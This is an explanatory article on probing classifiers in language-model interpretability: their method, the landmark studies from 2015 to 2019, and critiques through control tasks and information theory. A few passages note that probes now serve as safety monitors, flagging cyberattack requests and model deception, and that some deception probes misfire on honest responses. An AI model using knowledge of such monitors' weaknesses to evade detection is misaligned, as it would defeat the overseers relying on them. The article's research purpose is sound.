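# The rise and decline of probing classifiers and its lessons for interpretability research

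## What a probing classifier is and what its accuracy can mean

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small statistical model trained to predict a property of an input from a neural network's internal activity. The property may be a word's part of speech, a film review's sentiment, or whether a user wants help with a cyberattack. Training the probe does not change the network. If the probe predicts the property well on examples it was not trained on, the network's internal activity carries information about that property.

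Between about 2016 and 2021, computational linguists made probing a standard way to study what language models learn about grammar and meaning without being explicitly taught either. Critics objected that a probe shows what information a researcher can extract from a network, but not whether the network uses it, and experiments that change a network's internal activity became more common. Probes have since come back as a way to detect misuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google DeepMind drew on that work for the probes it now runs in its Gemini models.

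### Layers and representations

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every word that might come next. It learns to do this through training, without anyone programming in rules of grammar. As Millière (2024) describes in *Language Models as Models of Language*, the model's predictions are no better than chance at first. After each prediction, the training procedure compares it with the word that actually followed and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error.

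A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, or list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96). In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer performs two operations. Attention brings information from other tokens into a token's vector, and a feed-forward step then transforms each vector separately. Each operation adds its result to the token's existing vector. A token's vector after layer 10 is therefore its starting vector plus whatever the ten layers have added, a sum that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. After the last layer, a final step converts the vector into scores for the possible next words.

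A representation is the vector a model computes for one token at one layer, and researchers also call its entries activations. The entries have no labels, so you can't tell just by looking at the thousands of numbers a large model computes for "bank" at a middle layer whether they distinguish a riverbank from a lender. Most of the classic probing studies looked at BERT, which uses the text on both sides of a word, whereas GPT-style models use only the text before it.

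The word "representation" causes some confusion because different fields use it differently. Machine learning researchers use it for any internal vector. Philosophers of cognitive science, as Harding (2023) points out in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, use it for something that helps to explain behaviour. In their sense, if the system had not represented the property, it would have failed at the task. The notation of probing experiments follows the machine-learning sense, which does not imply that the vector helps to explain behaviour.

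### The parts of a probing experiment

The usual notation comes from Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*. Researchers take a model f that has already been trained for its own purpose, such as predicting words, and freeze its parameters. They run an input x through f and record f_l(x), the representation of x at layer l. A probing dataset, such as sentences in which linguists have marked every noun and verb, pairs inputs with the correct value z of the property. The probe g is a second model that predicts z from f_l(x). Researchers train g on one part of the probing dataset and score it on the rest, usually by accuracy, the share of held-out examples it gets right.

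Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, which measure it without changing it. The comparison is slightly too generous, because a probe, unlike a thermometer, has to be trained on the representations it measures. Belinkov writes a probe's score as a function of the probe, the model, the model's training data and the probing dataset. He gives the example of a score of 87.8, which can't be called high or low without something to compare it with.

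The simplest common probe is linear. Write h for the representation f_l(x), and let z be 1 if the input has the property and 0 if it does not. The probe multiplies each entry of h by a weight, adds the products and a constant b, and squeezes the total into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Training picks the weights w and the constant b that minimise the logistic loss, averaged over the training examples:

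loss = −[z log p + (1 − z) log(1 − p)]

The loss is near zero when the probe gives the right answer a high probability, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. For properties with more than two values, a set of weights for each value replaces w, and the softmax function replaces σ. Alain and Bengio note that training a linear probe is a convex problem, so the procedure can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the best solution.

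In an invented example, a network's representations have only two entries, and a probe is meant to separate nouns (z = 1) from verbs (z = 0). The probe is trained on four words and tested on four others.

| Word | Used for | h | z | w · h + b | p(noun) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | training | (2, 1) | 1 | 3.0 | 0.95 |
| river | training | (1, 2) | 1 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| sing | training | (−1, 1) | 0 | −1.5 | 0.18 |
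| carry | training | (−2, 2) | 0 | −3.0 | 0.05 |
| lamp | test | (2, 0) | 1 | 3.0 | 0.95 |
| walk ("a long walk") | test | (0.5, 1) | 1 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| bring | test | (−1, 0) | 0 | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| bark ("dogs bark") | test | (0.4, 2) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.65 |

With all weights at zero, the probe gives every word a probability of 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Each training step changes the weights by the average of (z − p)h over the four training words, multiplied by a step size. For the first entry, that average is (1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1) / 4 = 0.75. For the second entry and for b, the nouns and verbs cancel out. With a step size of 2, the first step gives w = (1.5, 0) and b = 0, which produces the last two columns of the table and reduces the training loss to about 0.13. Real training would continue for many more steps. If any p above 0.5 counts as "noun", the probe classifies all four training words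 and three of the four test words correctly, but misclassifies the verb "bark" as a noun. A researcher would report the 75% accuracy on the held-out test words and compare it with the 50% from always answering "noun".

In real models, a probe's accuracy depends on the layer and token it reads. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) calls accuracy "a property of a target at a position". *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports how accurately probes classify the sentiment of film reviews in open models such as Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Probes on the prompt reached 75.1% at layer 3 and about 90% at the middle, three-quarter and final layers. Averaged over layers, the accuracy of a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 87.4% at the prompt to 75.4% at the twentieth generated token.

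### Four claims from one score

Belinkov found that early researchers wrote about the "quality" of representations, or the "readability" or "extractability" of a property, often without defining these terms, and sometimes took a good probe score as showing how the model does its task. This vocabulary covers four different claims: that the property can be decoded, that it is easy to extract, that the model uses it, and that a detector built on the probe will work on new data.

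Decodability is the weakest claim and the only one that a probe's score addresses directly. It requires held-out accuracy clearly above a sensible baseline, which can be high even for an untrained network. When Alain and Bengio put probes on a small image-recognition network before training, its random features alone cut the error on handwritten digits from 8% to 2%. A probe also learns from labelled examples, so it may have "just learn[ed] the task itself", as *Designing and Interpreting Probes* puts it. One check is a control task, which gives the probe random labels that it can only memorise. A low score is even weaker evidence. Some of the probes in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* did not train reliably, and the paper treats this as a failure of the probe, not as evidence about whether the information is there. Recent work is often careful about these limits. *Model Internals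 Speak Volumes* (2026), for example, uses accuracy as a measure of decodability and makes no causal claim.

How easily a probe can extract a property from a representation is different from how much information the representation contains about it. Information theory measures the amount of information by mutual information, I(X; Y), which is how much learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. If a network computes Y from an input X, and then Z from Y alone, the data-processing inequality guarantees that I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y), so later layers can lose information about the input but cannot gain any. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) concludes that, under a mild assumption, BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does, so they are no better than plain text by this measure.

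Yet probes do better on later layers. On ResNet-50, an image classifier, Alain and Bengio's probes named the wrong object 94% of the time after the first block and 31% after the last. They compare a photograph of a lion with a hexadecimal dump of the same picture. The dump holds at least as much information, but a person can recognize the lion only in the photograph. A claim about how easily information can be extracted therefore needs a limit on the probe's form, size or training data, and a comparison of scores under that limit. *Conditional probing* (2021) specifies the permitted functions, the "probe family", before measuring anything. *Information-Theoretic Probing* instead recommends the best probe available, which makes sense for measuring total information but makes little sense for measuring ease of extraction.

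Most readers care about whether the model uses the property, and accuracy alone cannot show that it does. In the invented network above, the probe relies entirely on the first entry of h. Suppose the next layer multiplies that entry by zero. The probe's accuracy stays at 75%, but the distinction it found has no effect on any output. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives an equally small example at the output. A model must answer 0 or 1, and its scores for the two answers are (0, −2) when 0 is correct and (0, −1) when 1 is correct. It picks the higher score, so it always answers 0, even though the correct answer can always be read from its second score. Something similar happens in real models. In one test in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer on 73.9% of the trials where the model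 had answered wrongly.

Evidence that a model uses a property has to come from an intervention, a deliberate change to the activations that alters the information about the property and as little else as possible. If the output then changes, that is evidence of use. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers to close nested brackets, where the right answer depends on which open bracket came last. Probes could decode how deeply nested each position was. On harder versions of the task, their predictions correlated at 0.67 with the true depth, but removing the corresponding directions from the representation did not reduce accuracy. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, against about 1 point for a random link.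 Depth may still be used, since further interventions suggested that the attention step draws on the decoded directions when it forms the link. The results also come from networks with only two layers and one attention head per layer.

A detector can work whether or not the model uses the property, but the pattern the probe found must persist in the inputs the detector will receive. Testing this requires data that differ from the training data in the ways deployment inputs will, so a held-out portion of the same dataset is not enough. The test should count false alarms as well as misses. Kramár and colleagues turn a probe into a detector by setting a threshold τ and acting whenever p exceeds it. They found that probes trained on short prompts failed to generalise to long ones. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that linear probes for deception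 flag honest responses even in simple scenarios.

### Reading activations, changing them, and faithfulness

Probing is observational because it only reads a model's activations. Interventional methods change them. Activation patching, for example, copies activations from the model's run on one input into its run on another. Barez and colleagues use this distinction to define mechanistic interpretability, the research that tries to work out a network's internal computations. Their definition excludes probing without a causal test, though they recommend probes for generating hypotheses and for early detection.

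The line matters because of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches the computation that produced the output. In Harding's made-up example, BERT judges the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, would call this explanation plausible, meaning convincing to people, and they warn against mistaking plausibility for faithfulness. A judge who sees a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend may be worse off than one who sees none. A probe that decodes "verb" from the vector for "waltzes" makes the researcher's explanation more plausible. To test whether it is faithful, Harding proposes altering the vector until suitable probes decode "noun", keeping what other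 probes decode from it the same, and checking whether BERT's judgement improves. In practice nobody can hold everything else fixed, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies the computation it describes.

The usual account is that probes showed only what could be decoded from a model, while researchers wanted faithful explanations and turned to interventions instead. Parts of this account may be wrong. Probing may not have declined at all, but left linguistics and continued elsewhere. If researchers did turn away from it, the criticisms may have driven them, but so may new models, new tools and the arrival of a different research community. Someone choosing an interpretability project today needs to know whether this history is evidence against probes in general or only against using them for claims that accuracy cannot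 support.

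## The studies that spread probing, 2015 to 2019

Researchers first used probes to compare sets of word embeddings, which give each word the same vector in every sentence. Until then, they had usually tested an embedding by building it into a system for some practical task and measuring how well the system did. In 2015 Köhn, and separately Gupta and colleagues, trained classifiers to predict morphological, syntactic and semantic properties of words directly from their vectors, which allowed a more detailed comparison. Belinkov, whose review covers this period, describes these as perhaps the first probing studies. They tested only what a classifier could predict from a vector, but over the next four years researchers also began to use probes to describe how a network does its own task.

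### From words to images and sentences

In 2016 Shi, Padhi and Knight used linear probes on the vectors that a neural translation system updates as it reads a sentence. Unlike some older translation systems, this one had no grammar built in explicitly, so they asked, "What kind of syntactic information is learned, and how much?" (quoted in Belinkov). Their tasks included predicting the tense of the main verb and the sequence of main phrases in a sentence.

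Alain and Bengio proposed the same method for image recognition in the same year, partly as a tool for finding faults. They deliberately built a network far too deep for its task, with 128 layers for reading handwritten digits, and added a connection that let the signal bypass the first half. With this connection the network trained successfully, but probes found no useful signal in the bypassed layers. The falling training error did not reveal that half of the network was doing nothing.

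Others probed sentence embeddings, which compress a whole sentence into one vector. Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, compared two main ways of making them. The simpler way averages the vectors of the words. The other uses an LSTM, a network that reads words one at a time and updates a vector after each. The LSTM was trained as part of an autoencoder, in which a second network learns to rebuild the sentence from the final vector. The probes had one hidden layer and were trained to predict how long the sentence was, whether it contained a given word, and which of two words came first.

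Probes predicted sentence length with 82% to 87% accuracy from the larger LSTM vectors, compared with 20.1% for always giving the most common answer. They also reached 45% to 65% on averaged word vectors, which surprised the researchers because averaging seems to discard length. The probe could infer length from these averages because the entries of word vectors scatter around zero, so the average of many words lies closer to zero than the average of a few.

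Probes on averaged word vectors put two words in the right order 70% of the time, against 50% by chance, even though an average is the same whatever order the words come in. When Adi and colleagues removed the sentence vector and gave the probe only the two words, accuracy fell by about 3 points. The probe had mostly learned from its training data which English words tend to come before which others. On the largest LSTM vectors, accuracy was 91% and dropped sharply without the sentence vector, so those vectors did encode word order.

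Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik probed sentence vectors for semantic information in the same year. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) made the largest of these comparisons in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*. They wrote ten tasks, each with 100,000 training sentences, and applied them to three kinds of encoder (a network that turns a sentence into a vector). They tested each kind untrained and after training in seven different ways. The table gives their probes' accuracy, in per cent, on averaged word vectors and on one of the better encoders, an LSTM that reads in both directions and was trained to translate English into French.

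| Task | What the probe must tell | Commonest answer | Averaged word vectors | Translation encoder | Estimated human ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | which of six length ranges the sentence falls in | 20.0 | 66.6 | 80.1 | 100 |
| Word content | which of 1,000 words it contains | 0.5 | 91.6 | 58.3 | 100 |
| Tree depth | how many levels its parse tree has | 17.9 | 37.1 | 51.7 | 84.0 |
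| Top constituents | the sequence of its main phrases | 5.0 | 68.1 | 81.9 | 84.0 |
| Word swap | whether two neighbouring words have changed places | 50.0 | 50.8 | 73.7 | 98.0 |
| Tense | the tense of the main verb | 50.0 | 89.1 | 89.5 | 85.0 |
| Subject number | whether the subject is singular or plural | 50.0 | 82.1 | 90.3 | 88.0 |
| Object number | whether the object is singular or plural | 50.0 | 79.8 | 89.1 | 86.5 |
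| Odd word out | whether one noun or verb is a substitute | 50.0 | 54.2 | 73.2 | 81.2 |
| Clause order | whether the two clauses have changed places | 50.0 | 54.8 | 75.4 | 85.0 |

The high scores need careful interpretation. The tense probe did almost as well on averaged vectors as on the translation encoder, even though averaged vectors can't show which verb is the main one. In 95.2% of the test sentences, the main verb's tense was also the most common tense in the sentence, so a probe could succeed without finding the main verb. The tree depth and word swap tasks give better evidence that the encoder adds information, because averaged vectors did much worse on them. Some scores exceed the human ceiling because an automatic parser supplied the labels, and the ceiling for those tasks is the share of labels that a linguist found correct. Encoders with random weights also did surprisingly well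 on several tasks.

Conneau and colleagues also tested whether probe scores correlated with performance on a range of practical tasks. Across more than 40 sets of sentence vectors, only the word-content score correlated positively with performance on all of them. Encoders trained on logical inference between sentences did best on the practical tasks, but translation encoders did better on most of the grammatical probes, so the properties that most interested linguists were not a reliable guide to choosing an encoder.

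### Diagnostic classifiers

In *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) studied how a network reached its answers. They trained small recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time, to solve arithmetic written out in words, such as "( ten minus ( five plus three ) )". There are at least two ways to do this. A recursive solver works out each bracket separately and stores the unfinished results, while a cumulative solver keeps a running total. After the 3 in (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)), the recursive solver holds −1, the value of the current bracket, and the cumulative solver holds 6, which is 5 − 2 + 3.

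The team trained linear probes, which they called diagnostic classifiers, to predict each solver's intermediate values from the 15 numbers in the network's hidden state. Across 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, the probes' predictions correlated at 0.95 with the cumulative solver's running totals and at 0.52 with the recursive solver's values. Hupkes and colleagues concluded that the network follows something close to the cumulative strategy.

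Comparing two probes gives stronger evidence than a single accuracy score. Both probes were linear and read the same states, so the gap between them can't come from one being more powerful. But the fit was poor on expressions whose brackets nest to the right, such as (1 − (2 − (3 − 4))), where the researchers said the cumulative strategy does not need its memory of earlier operators. They took this to mean that the network departs from the strategy in its details. They did not test whether altering the running total inside the network changed its answer.

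### BERT's layers and the language-processing pipeline

By 2018 researchers had models such as ELMo and BERT, which compute a different vector for a word in each sentence. *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) introduced edge probing to study them. The probe receives only the vectors for one or two stretches of a sentence, such as a verb and its object, and labels them or the relation between them. Any information about the rest of the sentence has to come from the model. The four models tested did much better on syntax than vectors that ignore context, but only a little better on semantics.

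Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, then asked where in BERT each kind of information appears. Traditional language software first tags parts of speech, then parses the sentence, identifies names, works out who did what to whom (semantic roles), and finally decides which expressions refer to the same thing (coreference). Tenney and her colleagues trained edge probes for eight tasks on BERT and located each task in two ways.

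In the first, the probe receives a weighted mixture of all the layers and learns the weights as it trains. If s_l is the weight on layer l, and the weights sum to 1, the task's centre of gravity is the average layer:

centre of gravity = Σ l · s_l

In the second, they trained one probe on layer 0 (the word vectors before any context), another on layers 0 and 1, another on layers 0 to 2, and so on. Write Δ_l for the improvement in score when layer l becomes available. The expected layer is then

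expected layer = Σ l · Δ_l / Σ Δ_l, with both sums starting at l = 1

Suppose the scores for layers 0 to 3 are 80, 90, 94 and 96. The improvements are then 10, 4 and 2, and the expected layer is (1×10 + 2×4 + 3×2) / 16 = 1.5. This is roughly the layer at which the probe can first solve a typical example, excluding examples it can solve without context and those it never solves.

On the 24-layer version of BERT, both measures put parts of speech first, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The 12-layer version gave the same general order. Syntactic information was concentrated in a few layers, while semantic information was spread over most of the network. Individual sentences did not always follow the order. For "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", probes on the early layers labelled "toronto" as a place. The label changed to an organisation, the sports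 team, only after the probe for semantic roles had identified Toronto as the thing being smoked.

The result is much weaker than the paper's title. The biggest improvements came in layers 1 to 7, but the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues suggest that probes can guess many easy cases in early layers from shallow statistics. Named entities also fit the sequence badly, since many were solvable at layer 1 and the rest only gradually after that. In a pipeline, each stage uses the output of the one before. The order in which probes succeed is consistent with this, but the order would be the same if BERT computed coreference without using the parse.

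### The structural probe, step by step

The probes described so far give one label to a word, a phrase or a sentence. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, asked whether a model's vectors contain a sentence's whole parse tree. In the kind of tree they used, each word except the top one attaches to the word it depends on. In "Dogs chase small cats", both "dogs" and "cats" attach to "chase", and "small" attaches to "cats". The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them, so "dogs" and "small" are 3 apart. The distances between all pairs of words are enough to rebuild the tree, because any two words at distance 1 are linked.

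Their hypothesis was that a single linear map turns distances between vectors into distances in the tree. A language model's vectors carry much besides syntax, so the raw distance between two of them may say little about grammar. The map is a matrix B that multiplies each word's representation h_i and can discard whatever is irrelevant. The predicted distance between words i and j is the squared length of the difference between their mapped vectors:

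predicted distance = ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²

Training chooses B to bring these predictions as close as possible to the true distances d(i, j) in sentences that people have parsed:

minimise over B: Σ over sentences (1/N²) Σ over pairs i, j | d(i, j) − ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² |

N is the number of words in the sentence, and dividing by N² stops long sentences from dominating. B is the same for every sentence, so the probe can't store a separate tree for each one.

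Squared distances can match distances in a tree exactly. Suppose every link in a tree has a length of 1 and its own direction, at right angles to all the others. By Pythagoras, two words three links apart then have a squared distance of 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, the same as their distance in the tree. Stanford NLP's *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, the blog post that accompanied the paper, reports that squared distances also worked considerably better in practice.

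The last step turns the predicted distances into a tree. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) names Prim's algorithm for this step. The algorithm starts from any word and repeatedly adds the shortest link between a connected word and an unconnected one. Invented predictions for "Dogs chase small cats" show how it works.

| Pair of words | Distance in the tree | Predicted distance |
|---|---|---|
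| dogs – chase | 1 | 1.1 |
| chase – cats | 1 | 1.3 |
| cats – small | 1 | 0.8 |
| chase – small | 2 | 1.9 |
| dogs – cats | 2 | 2.2 |
| dogs – small | 3 | 2.7 |

Starting from "dogs", the algorithm links "chase" (1.1), then "cats" (1.3), then "small" (0.8). The tree is correct even though every prediction is slightly off. Researchers score a probe by the share of true links that its trees contain, leaving out punctuation and ignoring the direction of each link. Just joining neighbouring words would get two of the three links in this example.

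Hewitt and Manning tested ELMo and BERT on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of parsed English sentences. According to the website Oliver's Notes, the probe recovered 79.8% of the links in the parse trees from layer 7 of the 12-layer BERT and 82.5% from layer 15 of the 24-layer one. The baselines included ELMo's word vectors before any context is added, and two simple methods of adding context without learning grammar. No suitable map existed for any of these baselines, and Hewitt and Manning treat the contrast as evidence that whole syntax trees are "embedded implicitly in deep models' vector geometry".

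A second map is trained so that ‖Bh_i‖² matches a word's depth in the tree. This recovers the direction of a link, because the linked word nearer the top governs the other. Neither map identifies the type of link, such as subject or object. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) proposes a probe to do so.

The contrast with the baselines is good evidence that the trained models supply something the probe can't, but the percentages are harder to interpret. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* compared the structural probe with a more conventional parser that had the same small number of parameters. The parser recovered more links in seven of nine languages, including English, where it led by 11.1 percentage points. So the 82.5% figure reflects what one design of probe could recover, not the amount of syntax in BERT. Researchers still disagree about what kind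 of syntax such probes find. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) treats it as unclear whether they detect abstract structure or rely on statistical cues.

### Why probing was easy to adopt

Probing took little computation, because a researcher could run a dataset through a network once, save the representations, and train any number of probes on the saved copy. Alain and Bengio could run about 100 images a second through an image classifier, but could read 6,000 saved representations a second from disk. Conneau and colleagues pointed out that the method works on any encoder that produces a vector, whatever its internal design, so researchers could use the same tasks to test each new model.

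Most of the labels already existed. Tenney and colleagues took five of their eight tasks from OntoNotes, a collection of text with several layers of linguistic annotation, and the other three from existing datasets. Conneau and colleagues used an automatic parser to label several of their ten sentence tasks where hand-made labels were lacking. They released their data and tools, hoping these would become a standard. The Stanford NLP post came with code and trained probes for BERT.

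Shared models spared researchers the most time-consuming step that remained, training an encoder. In 2016 Adi and colleagues had to train their own LSTM encoders, which took about ten days each on one graphics processor. Three years later a researcher could start from BERT, which Google had already trained on 3.3 billion words. BERT was also more urgent to study, because it was displacing pipelines whose stages people could inspect, and nobody knew whether it had learned similar abstractions or only complicated statistics about which words occur together. Many groups could investigate that question using the same network.

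### What the authors said a probe would show

The inferences Belinkov quotes from early papers differ considerably. Ettinger and colleagues wrote of testing the "extractability" of information, which is close to what a probe measures. In a 2017 study of translation systems, Belinkov and his co-authors treated a classifier's performance as "a proxy to the quality of the extracted representations". Conneau and colleagues wrote that if a tense classifier succeeds, the encoder is "storing readable tense information into the embeddings it creates".

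Hupkes and colleagues made the strongest claim, that high accuracy indicates the information "is indeed computed by the network". They recognized that a more complex probe might infer features "that are not actually used by the network" and so preferred linear probes, but linear probes carry the same risk.

Researchers drew conclusions from a probe's failure as readily as from its success. Hupkes and colleagues wrote that low accuracy suggests the information "is not represented in the hidden state". Adi and colleagues stated as their basic premise that if they could not train a classifier to predict a property, "then this property is not encoded in the representation". They immediately softened this to "not encoded in a useful way", given how people were likely to use the vector.

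One of Conneau and colleagues' results illustrates why a low probing score may not mean that the information is missing. An autoencoder is trained to rebuild a sentence from its vector, so the vector should contain information about the words. Yet their probe identified the right word only 17.5% of the time on a bidirectional LSTM trained as an autoencoder, compared with 91.6% on simple averages of word vectors. They suggested that the LSTM's vectors might hold the information in a complex form that their probe could not easily read.

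By 2019 some researchers acknowledged the limits of probing. According to the Stanford NLP post, a probe can't determine whether a model has learned something, only whether the model encodes it "in a manner extractable by my probe". Tenney and colleagues warned that "the observation of a pattern does not tell us how it is used", and recommended combining probes with tests of the model's behaviour. But in their abstract they described BERT as revising "lower-level decisions" based on higher-level information, a claim about how the model works that they based entirely on what probes could extract from it.

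## Control experiments and the theory of what a probe measures

A probe's accuracy depends both on the representations it reads and on what it learns from its labelled examples. From 2018 on, researchers tried to separate the two. Some trained probes on untrained networks or on randomly assigned labels, and others tried to define mathematically what a probe measures. Their results undercut several conclusions of the early studies, but most of these critics proposed ways to repair probing.

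### Probes on untrained networks

Conneau and colleagues had already noticed that encoders with random weights did well on several of their tasks. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, looked into why. They compared LSTMs trained for four purposes, including translation and predicting the next word, with an untrained LSTM that had random weights. Their probes had one hidden layer and gave each word of Wall Street Journal text one of 45 part-of-speech tags. The table compares the probes' accuracy, in per cent, with that of a simple rule that gives each word its most frequent tag in the probe's training data.

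| Share of the labelled sentences used to train the probe | Simple rule | Untrained LSTM, first layer | Best trained LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89.9 | 93.7 | 97.0 |
| 10% | 88.6 | 90.5 | 96.1 |
| 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |

The untrained LSTM came within 3.3 points of the best trained one when the probes had all the labels, but with 1% of them it was 20 points behind and did worse than the simple rule. Zhang and Bowman suspected that an untrained LSTM still mixes neighbouring words into each vector, so a probe with enough examples can memorise which combinations of words go with which tags. To check, they trained probes to identify a nearby word from a vector, out of about 1,000 candidates. The probes did better on the untrained LSTM than on any trained one. The trained networks' lead in part-of-speech tagging therefore can't come from preserving more information about the surrounding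 words, which suggests that training had made grammatical categories easier to read from the vectors.

Zhang and Bowman also found a reason to doubt comparisons between layers. The first layer of most of their trained networks beat the second at part-of-speech tagging, but so did the first layer of the untrained network, by 93.7% to 90.5%. They concluded that the pattern may come from the design of a deep LSTM rather than from anything it learned. Although BERT has a different design, the same doubt applies to the order of layers that Tenney and colleagues reported for it, unless someone runs the same probes on an untrained copy.

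Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, ran a similar test on whole sentences. They built three kinds of random encoder on top of pretrained word vectors, so only the step that combines the words was random. On Conneau and colleagues' tense task, probes scored 86.6% on the best random encoders, 86.8% on InferSent and 90.2% on SkipThought. InferSent is trained on logical inference, while SkipThought is trained to predict neighbouring sentences, which takes about a month. Training mattered more when the task depended on word order. Probes that detected whether two clauses had been swapped scored 63.1% on the best random encoder and 68.9% on SkipThought.

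Some of the random encoders' success came from the size of their vectors, because a longer vector gives a linear probe more weights to fit. Plain averages of 300-dimensional word vectors gave 83.7% on tense. Expanding each word vector to 4,096 dimensions with a random matrix before averaging raised this to 86.3%. Wieting and Kiela therefore recommended comparing a trained encoder with a random one of the same size rather than with plain averages, which are too weak a baseline.

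### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, kept the trained network and randomised the labels instead. They assigned each word type (a distinct word, such as "dog") one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, with common tags more likely than rare ones. That tag became the correct label for every token of the type, meaning every occurrence of the word, in both the training and test sentences. If "dog" was assigned the adverb tag, for example, it was labelled an adverb in every sentence.

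Grammar is no help in predicting these labels. A probe has to work out from the vector which word it is looking at, and then recall the tag it memorised for that word. Its best possible score is the share of test tokens whose word types also appeared in training, plus whatever it gets right by chance on the rest. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as

selectivity = accuracy on the linguistic task − accuracy on the control task

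They made a second control task for dependency edges, where the real task is to find the word that a given word attaches to in the parse tree. The control task randomly assigns each word type one of three rules: always attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. The table gives results for the first layer of ELMo. The bilinear probe is the equivalent of a linear probe for pairs of words. Hidden layers have 1,000 units unless otherwise noted.

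| Task | Probe | Linguistic accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 97.2 − 80.6 = 16.6 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 89.0 − 82.4 = 6.6 |
| Dependency edges | One hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | 92.3 − 93.0 = −0.7 |

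Adding a hidden layer to the part-of-speech probe raised its accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones. The probe's score of 97.3% is therefore weak evidence about ELMo by itself, because the same probe could learn an arbitrary tag for almost every word. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units barely lowered accuracy on the real tags and removed much of this capacity. Dropout, then the most popular way to constrain probes, switches off random parts of the probe during training, but it did not reliably help.

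However, selectivity alone isn't enough to choose a probe. When predicting dependency edges, the probe with a hidden layer was less selective than the bilinear probe but found 3.3 percentage points more of the true links. Probes with hidden layers were still the most accurate after Hewitt and Liang tuned them for selectivity. They took this as a sign that ELMo holds some information about syntax trees in a form that a bilinear probe can't read.

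Hewitt and Liang's comparison of ELMo's layers shows how selectivity can change the interpretation of a probe's accuracy. A linear probe for part of speech scored 97.2% on the first layer, 96.6% on the second, and 96.3% on an untrained LSTM fed with ELMo's word vectors. By accuracy alone, the second layer looks hardly better than a random network. But selectivity was 26.0 on the first layer, 31.4 on the second and only 20.6 on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggested that probes predict the tag partly from the identity of the word, which is easier to read from the first layer. A probe that does well on the second layer therefore has to rely more on information the network has derived from context.

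Hewitt and Liang also found that different probes make different kinds of mistakes. The probe with a hidden layer often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, while the linear probe usually got such names right. They guessed that the more flexible probe had combined separate signs of "plural" and "proper noun" into a distinction of its own. Alain and Bengio had likened probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang preferred to compare them to craftspeople, whose work depends on their skill as well as their materials.

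### Probing as measuring information

Tiago Pimentel and colleagues objected in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that restraining the probe makes no sense if the aim is to find out how much information a representation holds. Let T be the tag of a word and R its representation. The mutual information between them is

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag, in bits, and H(T | R) is what remains of it once R is known. Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, because that would require the true probability of every tag for every vector. A probe supplies an estimate. Its average loss on a very large sample of new examples is

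loss = H(T | R) + KL

where KL measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones and is never below zero. So H(T) − loss is always at most I(T; R), and the better the probe, the closer it gets. Using a weak probe on purpose only makes the estimate worse.

On this view, a probe can learn to predict tags from R only if R contains information about tags, so Hewitt and Liang's question of whether the representation encodes the structure or the probe has learned the task is a false choice. Pimentel and colleagues also objected to the control task because it gives each word type one fixed tag. This removes the ambiguity that makes tagging interesting, since "love" can be a noun or a verb. The ideal solution to the control task is a lookup table, so maximising selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, even though people who learn a language memorise a great deal, including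 all of its words.

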